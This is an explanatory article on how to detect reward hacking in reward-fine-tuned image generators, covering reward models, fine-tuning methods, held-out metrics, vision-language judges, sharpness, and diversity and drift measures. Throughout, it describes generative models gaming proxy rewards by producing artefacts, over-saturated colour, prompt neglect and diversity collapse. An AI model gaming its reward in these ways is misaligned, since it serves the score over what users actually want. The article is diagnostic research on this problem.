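# How to tell whether a reward-fine-tuned generative model has reward-hacked: human preference studies, quality and diversity metrics, and the KL penalty

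## What reward fine-tuning does and how it can go wrong

Reward fine-tuning further trains a finished generative model so that its outputs score higher on a chosen measure, the reward. Developers of image generators use it because a model trained to imitate pictures from the web imitates drab ones as well as good ones, while most users want attractive pictures that fit their request. No formula measures those qualities, so training relies on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want and usually comes from a neural network that predicts their preferences. Because the score doesn't match those preferences perfectly, a generator can learn to raise it without producing better pictures.

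### From noise to picture

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix a known amount of random noise into a real image and have a network predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts, until a clean image remains. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses fifty such steps. The network also receives the prompt at every step, which steers the denoising towards images that match the words. Flow models are similar, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats the two kinds together because both turn random noise into the distribution of real images.

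The starting noise depends on a random seed. Given the same prompt and a new seed, an ordinary model draws a different picture, with another pose or background. Researchers in this field call this variation "diversity."

### Reward models

A reward model takes an image, and usually its prompt, and returns one number. To build one, researchers show people several images for the same prompt, record which they prefer, and train a network to reproduce the choices. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, did this by minimising, over all comparisons in which people preferred image $x_i$ to image $x_j$ for prompt $T$,

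$$-\log \sigma\big(f(T,x_i)-f(T,x_j)\big)$$

where $f$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred image scores well above the rejected one, and equal scores correspond to even odds. The score attaches to one image at a time. Nothing in it depends on what else the generator would have drawn for that prompt, which turns out to matter a great deal.

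*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which has a similar objective that also allows for ties. PickScore builds on CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a common space so that a picture is close to its description. The score in *Human Preference Score* (2023), called HPS, also builds on CLIP. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, HPSv2, which uses CLIP too but learns from a much larger set of choices. The LAION aesthetic score is simpler and predicts a rating from 1 to 10 for the image alone.

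| Reward model | Human judgements in its training data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | Ratings of single images, from the AVA collection of photographs and the Simulacra collection of generated images | CLIP plus a small network; receives no prompt |
| HPS | About 25,000 choices of one image out of two to four, by users of the chat platform Discord | CLIP |
| HPSv2 | 645,090 choices between two images, by hired annotators without art training | CLIP |
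| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons (some held back for testing), by annotators from a data-labelling company | BLIP, another image-and-text network |
| PickScore | 583,747 choices, ties included, by users of a web app who wrote the prompts themselves | CLIP |

These scores track preference only loosely. PickScore was 70.5 per cent accurate on held-out choices, with half a point awarded when either the user or the model, but not both, chose a tie. Human annotators scored 68.0 per cent on the same measure, and random guessing scored 56.8. Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman, but note that the annotators did not know what the user had in mind. ImageReward agreed with people on 65.1 per cent of its test comparisons, about the rate at which its annotators agreed with one another (65.3 per cent). Much of the error therefore comes from disagreement among people, which better engineering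 would not remove.

### Two ways to train on a reward

*Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), a practical handbook, divides the training methods by whether they use the reward model's gradient, which describes how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Policy-gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, don't need the reward's gradient. They treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each step the model receives the prompt and the current noisy image and picks a slightly cleaner one, and only the final image is rewarded. In GRPO, the variant that He and colleagues use, the model generates a group of images for one prompt. Each image gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the steps that produced above-average images more likely and the steps that produced below-average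 images less likely. Because training uses only the reward's value, any program that returns a number can serve as the reward, including one that reads the text in an image and checks its spelling.

Backpropagation through the reward needs a score with a usable gradient. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that human preference has no such gradient, but a network that imitates human preference does. The computer works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the score, traces those changes back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights, and adjusts the weights. Xu and colleagues traced the changes through one denoising step, picked at random between steps 30 and 40 of 40. They also mixed in the model's original training loss, partly to avoid what they call rapid overfitting.

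DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), the method of Clark and colleagues, can backpropagate the reward gradient through the entire sampling chain. Backpropagating through only the last step worked better, apparently because gradients explode over long chains. DRaFT maximised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an earlier policy-gradient method. On HPSv2, its best variant raised the score of the open model Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.2695 to 0.3536, while the highest score among the other off-the-shelf generators in the comparison was 0.2786. The gain is about nine times the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and that generator. The pictures may have improved that much, or the model may have learned to produce something that HPSv2 overvalues, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

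### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true objective gets worse. He and colleagues give a formal version. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy, and $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward that a model $\pi$ earns. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_\pi J(\pi,\tilde R)$$

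where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the generator as it was before fine-tuning. In words: some model that does as well as possible on the proxy does worse on the real goal than the model that training started from. A model that improves less than its score suggests has not hacked anything by this standard. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* sets a lower bar, under which a rising score without a matching gain in perceptual quality is enough.

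In image models, researchers describe three visible forms: artefacts and over-saturated colour, neglect of the prompt, and diversity collapse.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, the most systematic study of artefacts, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro-1B on each of four rewards: HPS, an object detector, a language-model-based check of prompt match, and HPS combined with the detector. Janus-Pro-1B builds an image token by token instead of denoising it. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated, unrealistic scenes, and adding the detector did not fix this. All four rewards led to broken structures, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

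One test suggests that existing reward models often miss visible flaws in images. The team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly flawed picture for the same prompt, and scored them with several of these models. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. The LAION aesthetic score did so in only 84, so it favoured the flawed picture more often than not. ImageReward did best among the existing models, with 133 pairs and seven ties. The set is small, and the same team proposes a new reward model as the remedy, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. A generator trained on such a score gets little or no penalty for drawing an extra arm. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress, over-optimisation filled the pictures with high-frequency texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms.

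Reward fine-tuning has a less consistent effect on how well images match the prompt. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, scores for correct composition and agreement with the prompt clearly fell. Clark and colleagues' model, trained on a mix of preference scores, sometimes drew highly detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained with DRaFT consistently scored below the original on CLIP's measure of text-image match, and that prompts containing the word "photo" produced cartoon-like images. The reward models may contribute directly, since PickScore sometimes scores the prettier image above the more faithful one. But fine-tuning can also help a model follow the prompt. Clark and colleagues' model almost always got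 "a raccoon washing dishes" right, while unmodified Stable Diffusion succeeded less than half the time.

Diversity collapse means that a model produces nearly identical outputs for a prompt, whatever the random seed. When Clark and colleagues trained a model on the LAION aesthetic score with 45 animal names as prompts, the images first improved and then converged on very similar high-scoring pictures. Jena and colleagues show the same collapse in a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, after training on PickScore. Its pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn, made from six seeds, lacked the variety of pose and background that the original model produced from the same seeds.

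### The dispute over the cause

Clark and colleagues see collapse as a symptom of a bad reward. They write, "Reward hacking points to deficiencies in existing rewards", and recommend fast fine-tuning partly as a way to find and repair those deficiencies. He and colleagues argue that a learned reward is accurate only near its training data, and that optimisation pushes images out of that region. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* attributes the weakness to reward gradients that are unreliable where small changes to the image change the score sharply. If any of these accounts is right, a good enough reward model would solve the problem.

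Jena and colleagues deny this, at least for diversity. They prove that if training only maximises expected reward, the best possible model for a given prompt puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image, whatever the reward.

Suppose only three images exist for a prompt, with scores of 9, 8 and 5, and the model draws them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. Its expected reward is 7.9. Moving the third image's share to the first raises that to 8.7, and moving the second image's share as well raises it to 9. An average cannot exceed its largest value, and it reaches that value only when all lower values have zero weight. Maximizing expected reward therefore eliminates the second image, even though it scores nearly as high as the first.

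The general proof follows the same logic with infinitely many images:

1. Training chooses a probability density $p(x)$ over images to maximise $\int p(x)\,r(x)\,dx$, where $r(x)$ is the reward, subject to the condition that the probabilities sum to one.
2. A standard device for such conditions, the Lagrange multiplier (here $m$), turns the problem into maximising $\int p(x)\,[r(x)-m]\,dx + m$.
3. If some image had a reward above $m$, piling ever more density on it would raise the total without limit and break the condition. So $m$ must be at least as large as every reward.
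4. Any image with a reward below $m$ makes the total smaller, so its density must be zero.
5. If $m$ were larger than every reward, all densities would be zero, and they could not sum to one. So $m$ equals the highest reward, and only an image that attains it keeps any probability.

The argument applies to each prompt separately. Variety between prompts can survive it, but variety between seeds cannot.

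The proof by Jena and colleagues assumes that the reward is not "flat" at its maximum, meaning that no whole region of images shares the top score. If several images still tie, any way of dividing the probability among them is equally optimal, so the objective allows a varied model but does not favour one. The proof also assumes that the model can represent any distribution, which a real network cannot do. It identifies the optimum of unconstrained training, but not how close a given run gets to it. In experiments, severe collapse occurred even when training adjusted only a small set of add-on weights. The proof does not cover training with a KL penalty, which changes the objective by penalising the model for moving away from the reference.

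The lemma also helps explain why an earlier attempt to prevent collapse failed. Clark and colleagues switched off a random part of the reward network at each evaluation, up to 95 per cent of it, but the model still collapsed. Jena and colleagues point out that, averaged over those random choices, the damaged network is just another fixed reward with its own single best image. Another attempt added a bonus for dissimilarity between images in the same training batch. The lemma does not cover this bonus, which depends on more than one image. At a large weight the bonus did increase variety, but the images became overly stylised and their aesthetic scores fell.

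The lemma called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" proves something narrower than its name suggests. If the proxy reward matched the true reward for every image, a model that maximised the proxy could not do worse on the true reward than the reference model. Such a proxy is therefore unhackable by He and colleagues' definition, yet the lemma still predicts that the model would collapse to producing the same best image every time.

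That is a failure only if variety was part of the true objective, as it plainly is for many uses. The web app behind PickScore shows a user two images and replaces the one the user rejects with another from the same prompt. With a collapsed model, the replacement would look like the rejected image. If people value the set of images they can choose from, even an accurate score for single images cannot express what they want, and collapse is reward hacking in the full sense. Clark and colleagues would then be right that the reward is deficient, but the deficiency would be that it scores images one at a time, which more preference data of the same kind would not fix. For artefacts, the clean-versus-flawed pairs point to ordinary errors in the reward models, which the lemma does not help explain.

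The literature uses "reward hacking" in two ways. Hong and colleagues use it for a proxy that improves at the expense of the true goal. Jena and colleagues use it for a model that produces only a very small subset of possible images, whether or not each one is good. From here on, "reward hacking" means the first and "diversity collapse" means the second. Diversity collapse counts as reward hacking only when variety was part of what people wanted from the model.

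## Checking quality with scores the model was not trained on

The training score can rise even if the pictures haven't improved, so researchers also score the pictures with held-out metrics, which are automatic scores not used in training. These should improve too if the pictures got better, but they may not if the model has only exploited a weakness in the reward model.

### Running the check

1. Before training, choose the reward and at least two held-out metrics. One should measure the same quality as the reward, such as a second preference score. Another should measure something the reward might sacrifice, such as how well the image matches the prompt.
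2. Set aside prompts that training will not use, and fix the random seeds.
3. Save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, at regular intervals. The untuned model is step zero.
4. Generate images from every checkpoint with the same prompts and seeds, and compute all the scores.
5. Plot each score's change from step zero. The scales differ a great deal (Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets roughly 24 on HPSv2.1, 21 on PickScore and just under zero on ImageReward), so the direction of a change is easier to compare than its size.

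If the training score keeps rising after the held-out scores stall or fall, that suggests reward hacking. Many teams would stop training at that point, but doing so uses the held-out scores to choose the checkpoint. An unbiased report of the chosen model's quality then requires another score that played no part in training or in that choice.

Scores the model was not trained on can disagree about whether it has reward-hacked. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* reports results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2 with AlignProp, a method that backpropagates the reward through a randomly chosen number of denoising steps. On the HPSv2 test prompts, HPSv2.1, a later version of the training reward, rose from 23.57 to 24.93. PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, while ImageReward rose from −0.069 to 0.032. The paper describes the result as mild reward hacking with "decreased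 auxiliary rewards", but only one of the two auxiliary rewards decreased, and someone tracking only ImageReward would have seen no sign of it.

### Four rewards, eight scores

Hong and colleagues ran the check on a larger scale during the four Janus-Pro-1B runs described earlier, which lasted about 3,000 steps each. They used HPSv2 as the HPS reward, Grounding DINO as the object detector, and ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, to check prompt match. During training they tracked these three scores and five others. The LAION aesthetic score measures appearance, PickScore measures preference, and DeQA measures image quality. VQAScore measures prompt match by asking a vision-language model a question about the image. UnifiedReward covers both quality and prompt match.

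| Training reward | What rose | What fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, LAION aesthetic score | Detector score, ORM |
| Object detector | Detector score | HPSv2, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPSv2, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA |
| HPSv2 and detector | Steadier, more moderate gains | Biases of each reward remained |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend under any of the four rewards. This result is most informative for HPSv2, because PickScore, like HPSv2, was trained on people's choices between generated images. If training with HPSv2 had produced images that people generally prefer, PickScore should have risen. The paper plots the HPSv2 run only up to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

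The larger Janus-Pro-7B behaved similarly. Training it with the detector as the reward raised its detector and ORM scores, which both reward recognisable objects, but did not improve its HPSv2, aesthetic or DeQA scores.

Each of these curves covers a single category of prompts, according to the panel labels on Hong and colleagues' poster. For example, the detector curve uses prompts about spatial relations, and the ORM curve uses prompts about colour. The curves are evidence that scores can diverge, but they don't show how large the divergence is on average.

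The pictures also differed by reward. HPSv2 led to over-saturated scenes, while the detector and ORM led to plainer compositions built around one object, with less variety and realism. Artefacts appeared under all four rewards, and Hong and colleagues treat them as a universal form of reward hacking, but it is less clear that training caused them. Their main gallery compares models trained with and without an added penalty for artefacts, and leaves out the untuned Janus-Pro. Their own artefact score, which is higher for cleaner images, showed no meaningful increase during training on the existing rewards. A flat curve would show only that training failed to remove artefacts the model already produced, not that it added them.

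### Testing the scores on known flaws

The 202 pairs of clean and flawed images described earlier test the metrics themselves. Accuracy here counts a tie as half a point.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
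| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would typically give a result within about 3.5 points of 50 per cent. DeQA, like HPSv2, is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while MANIQA and the aesthetic score fall far enough below 50 per cent to suggest that something in the flawed pictures systematically raises these scores.

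The middling accuracies of the detector, ORM and UnifiedReward come instead from the many pairs they scored identically. When their scores differed, the clean picture scored higher about three times in four. During training, a tie doesn't discourage an artefact, but a higher score for the flawed picture encourages it.

Hong and colleagues built a detector, ArtifactReward, to fill this gap. It prompts an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of the answer "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". To find the wording of the question, a program repeatedly gave a language model examples misclassified using the current question, prompted it for a better one, and kept the versions that best separated clean from flawed images.

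The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how well the detector performs. Hong and colleagues tuned the question on a set of about 200 labelled samples and report no separate test set, so the detector may have had an advantage on these pairs that the other scores lacked. The detector also can't serve as a held-out metric for any model trained on it. The same applies to every reward in a combination, so a team that trains on both HPSv2 and PickScore has one fewer independent check than a team that trains on only one of them.

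### Why agreement proves little

Rises in several held-out metrics are independent evidence of improvement only if the metrics have different errors.

HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic score all build on CLIP. The aesthetic score depends on CLIP most directly, because it is a small network that receives only CLIP's numerical summary of the image. If CLIP summarises a hand with five fingers and a hand with six in almost the same way, the small network can hardly distinguish them. HPSv2 and PickScore adjust CLIP itself during training, so they can learn distinctions it originally missed, but they start with its weaknesses. One weakness, described in *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), is that CLIP treats a description rather like a bag of words, so it handles relations between objects poorly.

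The preference models were also trained on similar data, mostly choices between generated images. If He and colleagues are right that a learned reward is accurate only near its training data, optimisation can push a generator towards images for which all of these scores are unreliable.

In one of Hong and colleagues' example pairs, for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM gave them 0.60 and a perfect 1.0, and the detector gave both 0.9. These three scores have quite different designs, but none of them ranked the clean image higher. ArtifactReward did, giving it 0.79 and the flawed image 0.44.

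Checking a second or third score helps less when the scores make the same mistakes. HPSv2, DeQA and the aesthetic score ranked the flawed image higher in 94, 98 and 118 of the 202 pairs, respectively. All three would be wrong together in about 27 pairs if their mistakes were unrelated, and in 94 if the mistakes overlapped as much as possible. Hong and colleagues report only each score's total, so the real overlap is unknown.

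Using a metric with a different encoder doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) reports a "scoring paradox" for images made from prompts refined by a language model, and finds it in both CLIP-based scores such as PickScore and BLIP-based scores such as ImageReward. In the AlignProp run, BLIP-based ImageReward rose with the training reward while CLIP-based PickScore fell, the reverse of what their encoders alone would suggest. It seems safer to test candidate metrics on pairs with known flaws, and record which pairs each one gets wrong, than to infer their independence from how they were built.

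If a held-out score falls while the reward rises, the gains are specific to the reward, but the images may not be worse. The LAION aesthetic score, for example, tends to favour flawed images, so a model could lower it by generating cleaner ones.

All these metrics also score one image at a time, so even perfect agreement among them would not rule out diversity collapse. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods get high automatic scores but often converge on a single style or on overexposed images.

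### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. Researchers can prompt it directly with questions about an image's realism or missing objects, which makes it a popular substitute for human raters.

WISE, a benchmark by Niu and colleagues, tests image generators on 1,000 prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" should produce a violin. A May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each image from 0 to 2 on consistency, realism and aesthetic quality. Consistency is how fully the image reflects the prompt, realism covers physical plausibility, materials and spatial relations, and aesthetic quality covers composition, colour and style. The overall score is a weighted average of the three, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

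When Hong and colleagues evaluated their models on WISE, the small model they had called reward-hacked scored higher than its untuned version on every criterion. The larger tuned model scored lower than its untuned version on consistency and realism.

| Model | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, trained on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
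| 1B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, trained on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

GPT-4o's ratings and the visual inspection seem to disagree about the small model because they measure different things. The inspection checked selected pictures for distorted objects and unnatural colour. WISE mainly measures whether the picture shows the right thing, so a violin with a warped neck and garish colours can still score well. The untuned 1B model also started from a low level, so training may have made its pictures better overall while leaving them visibly flawed. In that case, the tuned model would not have hacked the reward by He and colleagues' definition, which requires a result worse than the reference model.

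The HPSv2 run began to collapse soon after step 1,200, so early and late checkpoints could also lead to opposite conclusions. The benchmark tables give one result per model without naming the training step.

The 7B results fit the inspection much better. Aesthetics rose by 0.10 while realism fell by 0.07, as one would expect from vivid but implausible pictures. GPT-4o also gave much higher realism ratings to the models trained with ArtifactReward, so it seems to detect artefacts to some extent. That evidence is not fully independent, because ArtifactReward is itself a vision-language model and the two may favour the same kinds of images.

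Scores from other judges add to the doubt about the small model. EvalAlign, which also uses a vision-language judge, scores faithfulness, meaning how accurately the content matches reality and the prompt. Hong and colleagues report that training on HPSv2 lowered this score from 0.764 to 0.757 in the 1B model and from 0.869 to 0.854 in the 7B model. LMM4LMM uses two fine-tuned judges, one for perceived quality and one for match with the prompt. In the 1B model, perceived quality rose from 0.406 to 0.424 and prompt match barely moved; in the 7B model, both fell. Some of these differences are tiny, but HPSv2 training lowered the larger model's scores for realism or faithfulness to the prompt on all three benchmarks, while the smaller model's results were mixed.

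WISE's overall score is a poor indicator of reward hacking, even when its judge detects the problem. Realism has a weight of only 0.2, so a gain of 0.03 in consistency outweighs a loss of 0.10 in realism. The scores for the separate criteria are more useful here than the total.

Only people could settle whether the small HPSv2 model produces better pictures than the untuned one, and Hong and colleagues ran no human preference study of their trained models. The human judgement in their work came from the labels on the diagnostic pairs and the team's own inspection. Niu and colleagues report that their score agrees with people more closely than the other automatic metrics they tested. That supports using it to rank ordinary generators, such as the twenty released models in their benchmark, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o can replace people in judging models trained hard against a reward,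 whose pictures may have unusual faults.

### Rewards that react to tiny changes

A model can also raise its score through details that viewers would hardly notice. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which changes too small to see alter the classifier's output. Training on a reward's gradient resembles a search for such changes.

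The paper measures this weakness as the reward's sharpness:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

Here $r(x)$ is the score of image $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a change to its pixels no larger than $\rho$. Sharpness is the average drop in score under the most damaging change within that limit. To save computation, that change is approximated by a single step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Suppose an image scores 0.30. If the worst tiny change lowers the score to 0.29, the score is fairly robust. If it falls to 0.20, a third of the score depended on details that viewers might not notice.

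The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with a version of DRaFT and tracked sharpness throughout. As sharpness rose, held-out scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.802 for PickScore and −0.669 for ImageReward. The paper presents this as a link between sharpness and human preference, but the team used PickScore and ImageReward in place of human judgments. The team concedes that this works only if the reward models have complementary weaknesses, an assumption that shared blind spots call into question. The measurements also come from successive stages of training, and two quantities that each change steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

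As a remedy, the team trains on a "flattened" reward, which is the lowest score within a small neighbourhood of the image, so a gain counts only if it survives tiny changes. The team applies the same idea to small changes in the generator's weights. With both techniques, AlignProp's PickScore rose from 20.21 to 21.53 and its ImageReward rose from 0.032 to 0.528, and both scores were well above the untuned model's.

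HPSv2.1 rose as well, from 24.93 to 32.02. The large increase suggests that flattening the reward also helped a weak method optimise. If AlignProp had been earning much of its score through fragile details, a reward that ignores them would probably have lowered that score or slowed its growth. Gains were smaller for methods that already worked well. PickScore went from 21.96 to 22.13 with ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, and from 21.91 to 21.92 with DRTune, which backpropagates through a spread of denoising steps. The paper's main table shows DRTune's ImageReward rising from 0.842 to 1.452, but the paper's text and supplement give the second figure as 0.903. A study with 17 raters favoured the flattened reward, though the team calls the study too small for firm conclusions.

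Held-out metrics should be fairly good at exposing pixel patterns tuned to one network's gradient, because such patterns are unlikely to raise another network's score unless the two networks share the same weakness. Extra limbs are harder to catch this way, because several reward models don't penalize them, for reasons unrelated to fragile gradients.

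## Measuring diversity and comparing models at equal reward

Scores for single images can't detect diversity collapse, so researchers also generate several images for each prompt, changing only the random seed, and measure how much those images differ. They measure drift as the distance between the fine-tuned model's images and the reference model's. Diversity and drift can change separately. For example, a model that switches from photographs to equally varied cartoons has drifted far without losing diversity.

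### Average distance between images

A simple measure of diversity is the average distance between images that share a prompt. For $n$ images,

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images. Researchers compute $D$ for each prompt and then average over prompts. Four images give six pairs, and 64 images give 2,016.

Comparing raw pixels would be a poor choice for $d$, since moving a cat slightly to the left changes a great many pixels. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the images inside a trained vision network instead:

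$$d(x,y)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot\big(f^l_{hw}(x)-f^l_{hw}(y)\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f^l_{hw}(x)$ is the network's feature vector for image $x$ at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, scaled to unit length. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ are learned from human judgements of similarity. LPIPS compares the two images position by position, so it is highly sensitive to texture and placement. It can assign a large distance to a picture and its mirror image, although the mirrored one would be of little use to someone who wants a different picture.

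DreamSim gives each image a single embedding, a list of numbers that describes the whole picture. Its developers joined the embeddings of three vision networks (CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO) and tuned the result on human judgements of similarity. If $z(x)$ is the embedding scaled to unit length, the distance between two images is $1-z(x)^\top z(x')$. The average distance then has a convenient form, which Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give as

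$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-z(x)^\top z(x')\big]=1-\big\|\mathbb{E}[z(x)]\big\|^2$$

If all the embeddings point the same way, their average has length 1 and diversity is zero. The more directions they point in, the shorter the average becomes.

Published DreamSim figures don't all use the same scale. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the squared distance between embeddings, which is twice the distance above when the embeddings have unit length. The untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, scores 0.65 in that paper and 0.30 in Passaro and colleagues' paper. The factor of two explains most of the gap, and different prompts and versions of DreamSim presumably explain the rest.

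### Counting distinct images

The average distance between images can be the same for a set that repeats a few images and a set of moderately different ones. Suppose four images form two pairs of duplicates, with a distance of 0 within each pair and 1 between images from different pairs. The average over all six pairings is 0.67. Four images that are all 0.67 apart have the same average but give a user four options instead of two.

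The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different images. To compute it, researchers fill a matrix with the similarity of every pair of images, where 1 means identical, and find the matrix's eigenvalues. Roughly speaking, these show how the set's variety divides among independent directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

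Four identical images score 1, because one eigenvalue accounts for the entire sum. Four images with no similarity to one another score 4. In the example above, with similarity equal to one minus distance, the two pairs of duplicates score 2 and the four equally spaced images score about 3.5.

The Vendi score depends on the network used to compute similarities between images, and it can't exceed the number of images. It also tends to rise with that number, so Liu and colleagues compare models only at the same sample size.

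### Why pooling prompts can hide collapse

Both measures can be misleading if researchers mix images from different prompts. The example below uses three prompts (a cat, a harbour and a bowl of fruit) with four images each. The distances are invented, and for simplicity the harbour and fruit images have the same average distances as the cat images.

| | Untuned model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
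| Six distances among the four cats | 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Average distance within a prompt | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Distance between images from different prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average over all 66 pairs | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The collapsed model has lost 95 per cent of its diversity within each prompt, but the pooled average has fallen by only 15 per cent because just 18 of the 66 pairs share a prompt. With 40 prompts and four images each, fewer than 2 per cent of pairs would share one, and the collapse would barely show in the pooled averages, which would be 0.792 and 0.785.

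The Vendi scores of Liu and colleagues seem to have this problem. The team generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, and the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 78.96. A set of 40 images can score at most 40, so the team must have pooled images from more than one prompt. A model that always drew the same picture for a given prompt could in principle still score close to 40 when images from all 40 prompts are pooled. When the team repeated the evaluation with 100 prompts, the untuned model's Vendi score rose to 94.11, while its DreamSim diversity, which the team computed within prompts, barely changed (0.748 to 0.751).

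Variety pooled across prompts is still worth measuring, because giving every prompt the same look is a fault. But measuring it requires a separate test, with prompts chosen to call for different outputs.

### Distance from the reference model

The usual measure of drift is the Fréchet distance. Researchers pass the images from both models through a vision network and compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features. The covariance records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. For a fine-tuned model $p$ and a reference model $q$,

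$$\text{FD}(p,q)=\|\mu_p-\mu_q\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2\big(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

When the features come from Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, this distance is called the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Many papers use FID to compare generated images with real ones, but the studies of drift described here compare the tuned model's images with the untuned model's. Passaro and colleagues also compute the distance with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. The distance doesn't measure changes in the images that leave the chosen network's features unchanged.

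A Fréchet distance combines a shift in the mean with a change in spread, so either can produce the same value. If images had only one feature, the formula would reduce to $(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2+(\sigma_p-\sigma_q)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the reference model has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distance is then 0.81 both for a model that has collapsed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and for a model that has changed its style but kept all its variety, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1.

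Jena and colleagues object to this mixture because preference training is meant to move the model away from the reference, towards images that people like better, and a drift measure penalises this intended change. Their alternative, Spectral Distance, compares only the spread of the two sets and is unaffected by a shift between them. It would penalise the collapsed model in the example and give the restyled one a distance of zero. However, it can't distinguish a desirable shift from a harmful one, so a model that produced varied pictures of the wrong subject could also get a perfect score.

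Sample size also affects the measured distance. The standard Inception features have 2,048 numbers per image, while Passaro and colleagues estimate drift from 64 images per prompt. With so few images, even two fresh sets from the same untuned model would be some distance apart. Measuring that distance would give a baseline for the other figures. Liu and colleagues list an FID of exactly zero for their untuned models, but it can't serve as this baseline because it evidently comes from comparing the reference images with themselves.

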